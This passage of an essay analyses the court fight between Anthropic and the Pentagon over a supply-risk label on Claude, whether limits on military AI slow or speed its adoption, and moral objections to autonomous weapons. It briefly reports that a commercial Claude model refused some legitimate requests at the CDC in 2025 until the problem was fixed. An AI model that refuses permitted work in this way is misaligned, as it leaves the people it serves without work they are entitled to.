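The appeals court in Washington was more reluctant to overrule the Pentagon. In April it had weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In September, Katsas and Rao held for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security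 risk in the continued use of Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

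The judges' worry about Claude's unpredictability fits poorly with the argument for speed. If Claude is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to rely on, that is also a reason not to let it control weapons without supervision, as one of Anthropic's two conditions required. The Pentagon has a stronger argument about who should decide on such limits.

There is little evidence that the two conditions ever delayed an operation. The clearest recorded case of a restriction interfering with work was at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some requests in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The Pentagon probably lost more time to the dispute itself than to the conditions. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, six times as long as Hegseth allows for installing a new model.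 Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the technology and talent of a leading AI company. The Pentagon can reply that it has other suppliers, and that a clear rule now will save it from arguing with each of them later.

### Can limits make adoption faster?

In 2022, the Pentagon held that trust in AI speeds its adoption. For example, the warship captain in Steckler's Carnegie study who put off an AI update might have changed his mind if he had seen better evidence that it worked.

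The Air Force had more success with a system that takes control of an F-16 when the plane is about to hit the ground. Its designers knew that pilots would switch off anything that interfered with normal flying, so they tested it until it stepped in only at the last moment. The system has saved at least ten pilots since 2014. The example shows that testing can earn trust, but not that it can do so quickly, because the Air Force had begun the research in the 1980s.

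Soldiers can also come to trust a weapon by using it. Ukrainian units adopted AI-guided drones without years of formal trials because they could see which ones hit. Trust helps only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, and the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted theirs too much. Limits seem most likely to speed adoption when they give users accurate information about where a system fails, which helps much more than approval from a distant headquarters.

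### Two moral objections

Some people think that, whether or not limits save time, a soldier must not kill civilians deliberately and a machine must not decide who dies, even if obeying these rules loses a battle. On this view, the Pentagon should not decide on limits by comparing risks, just as a state that bans torture does not reconsider the ban whenever torture might be useful.

Supporters of military AI can also answer in moral terms. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. If he is right, a delay in fielding them could lead to more civilian deaths. Only tests can show whether the machines are more careful. Arkin's argument also doesn't answer the objection that being killed by a machine's decision is a wrong in itself.

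Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to the race as a whole, arguing that it makes violence more likely. She and the political scientist Neil Renic describe how AI targeting turns people into data for a system to process, which makes killing more routine and weakens the restraint of those who take part. Schwarz has also examined the influence of venture capital investors, who need defence companies to grow fast and so benefit from a sense of urgency. If she is right, safeguards on each weapon will not be enough, because the pressure to produce and use more weapons will remain.

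The war with Iran gives Schwarz's argument some support, because faster targeting allowed a great many strikes that brought little strategic success. But her claim is hard to test, since Iran might have been bombed just as heavily with older software. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept up an arms race for decades without fighting each other directly. Those who put speed first would add that falling behind can invite an attack. Schwarz's argument is more persuasive about how states fight, which people who used such systems have described, than about whether states go to war.

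### Is "balance" the right word?

A military can trade only some ethical and legal limits for speed, although officials and commentators often speak of balancing speed against ethics and law as a whole. The Pentagon can shorten a test or rewrite Directive 3000.09, and it should weigh the time saved against the added risk. Hegseth's board can waive requirements of this kind.

Other limits are set by law, and the Pentagon has no authority to waive them to move faster. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime however urgent the situation. Hegseth's strategy reflects this in principle, since it calls for lawful uses and lets the board waive only non-statutory requirements.

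The law leaves some room for judgement. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. A crew facing an incoming missile can lawfully do less checking than a planner who has a week. But a military that has chosen to process thousands of targets a day will find it harder to plead lack of time, because it set the pace itself.

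Nguyen points out that the dispute with Anthropic did not settle who sets the limits: the company, the executive, the courts or Congress. He thinks Congress should set them. A law limiting AI surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and the board could not waive it. It would also address the Pentagon's objection that a private company was making the rules.
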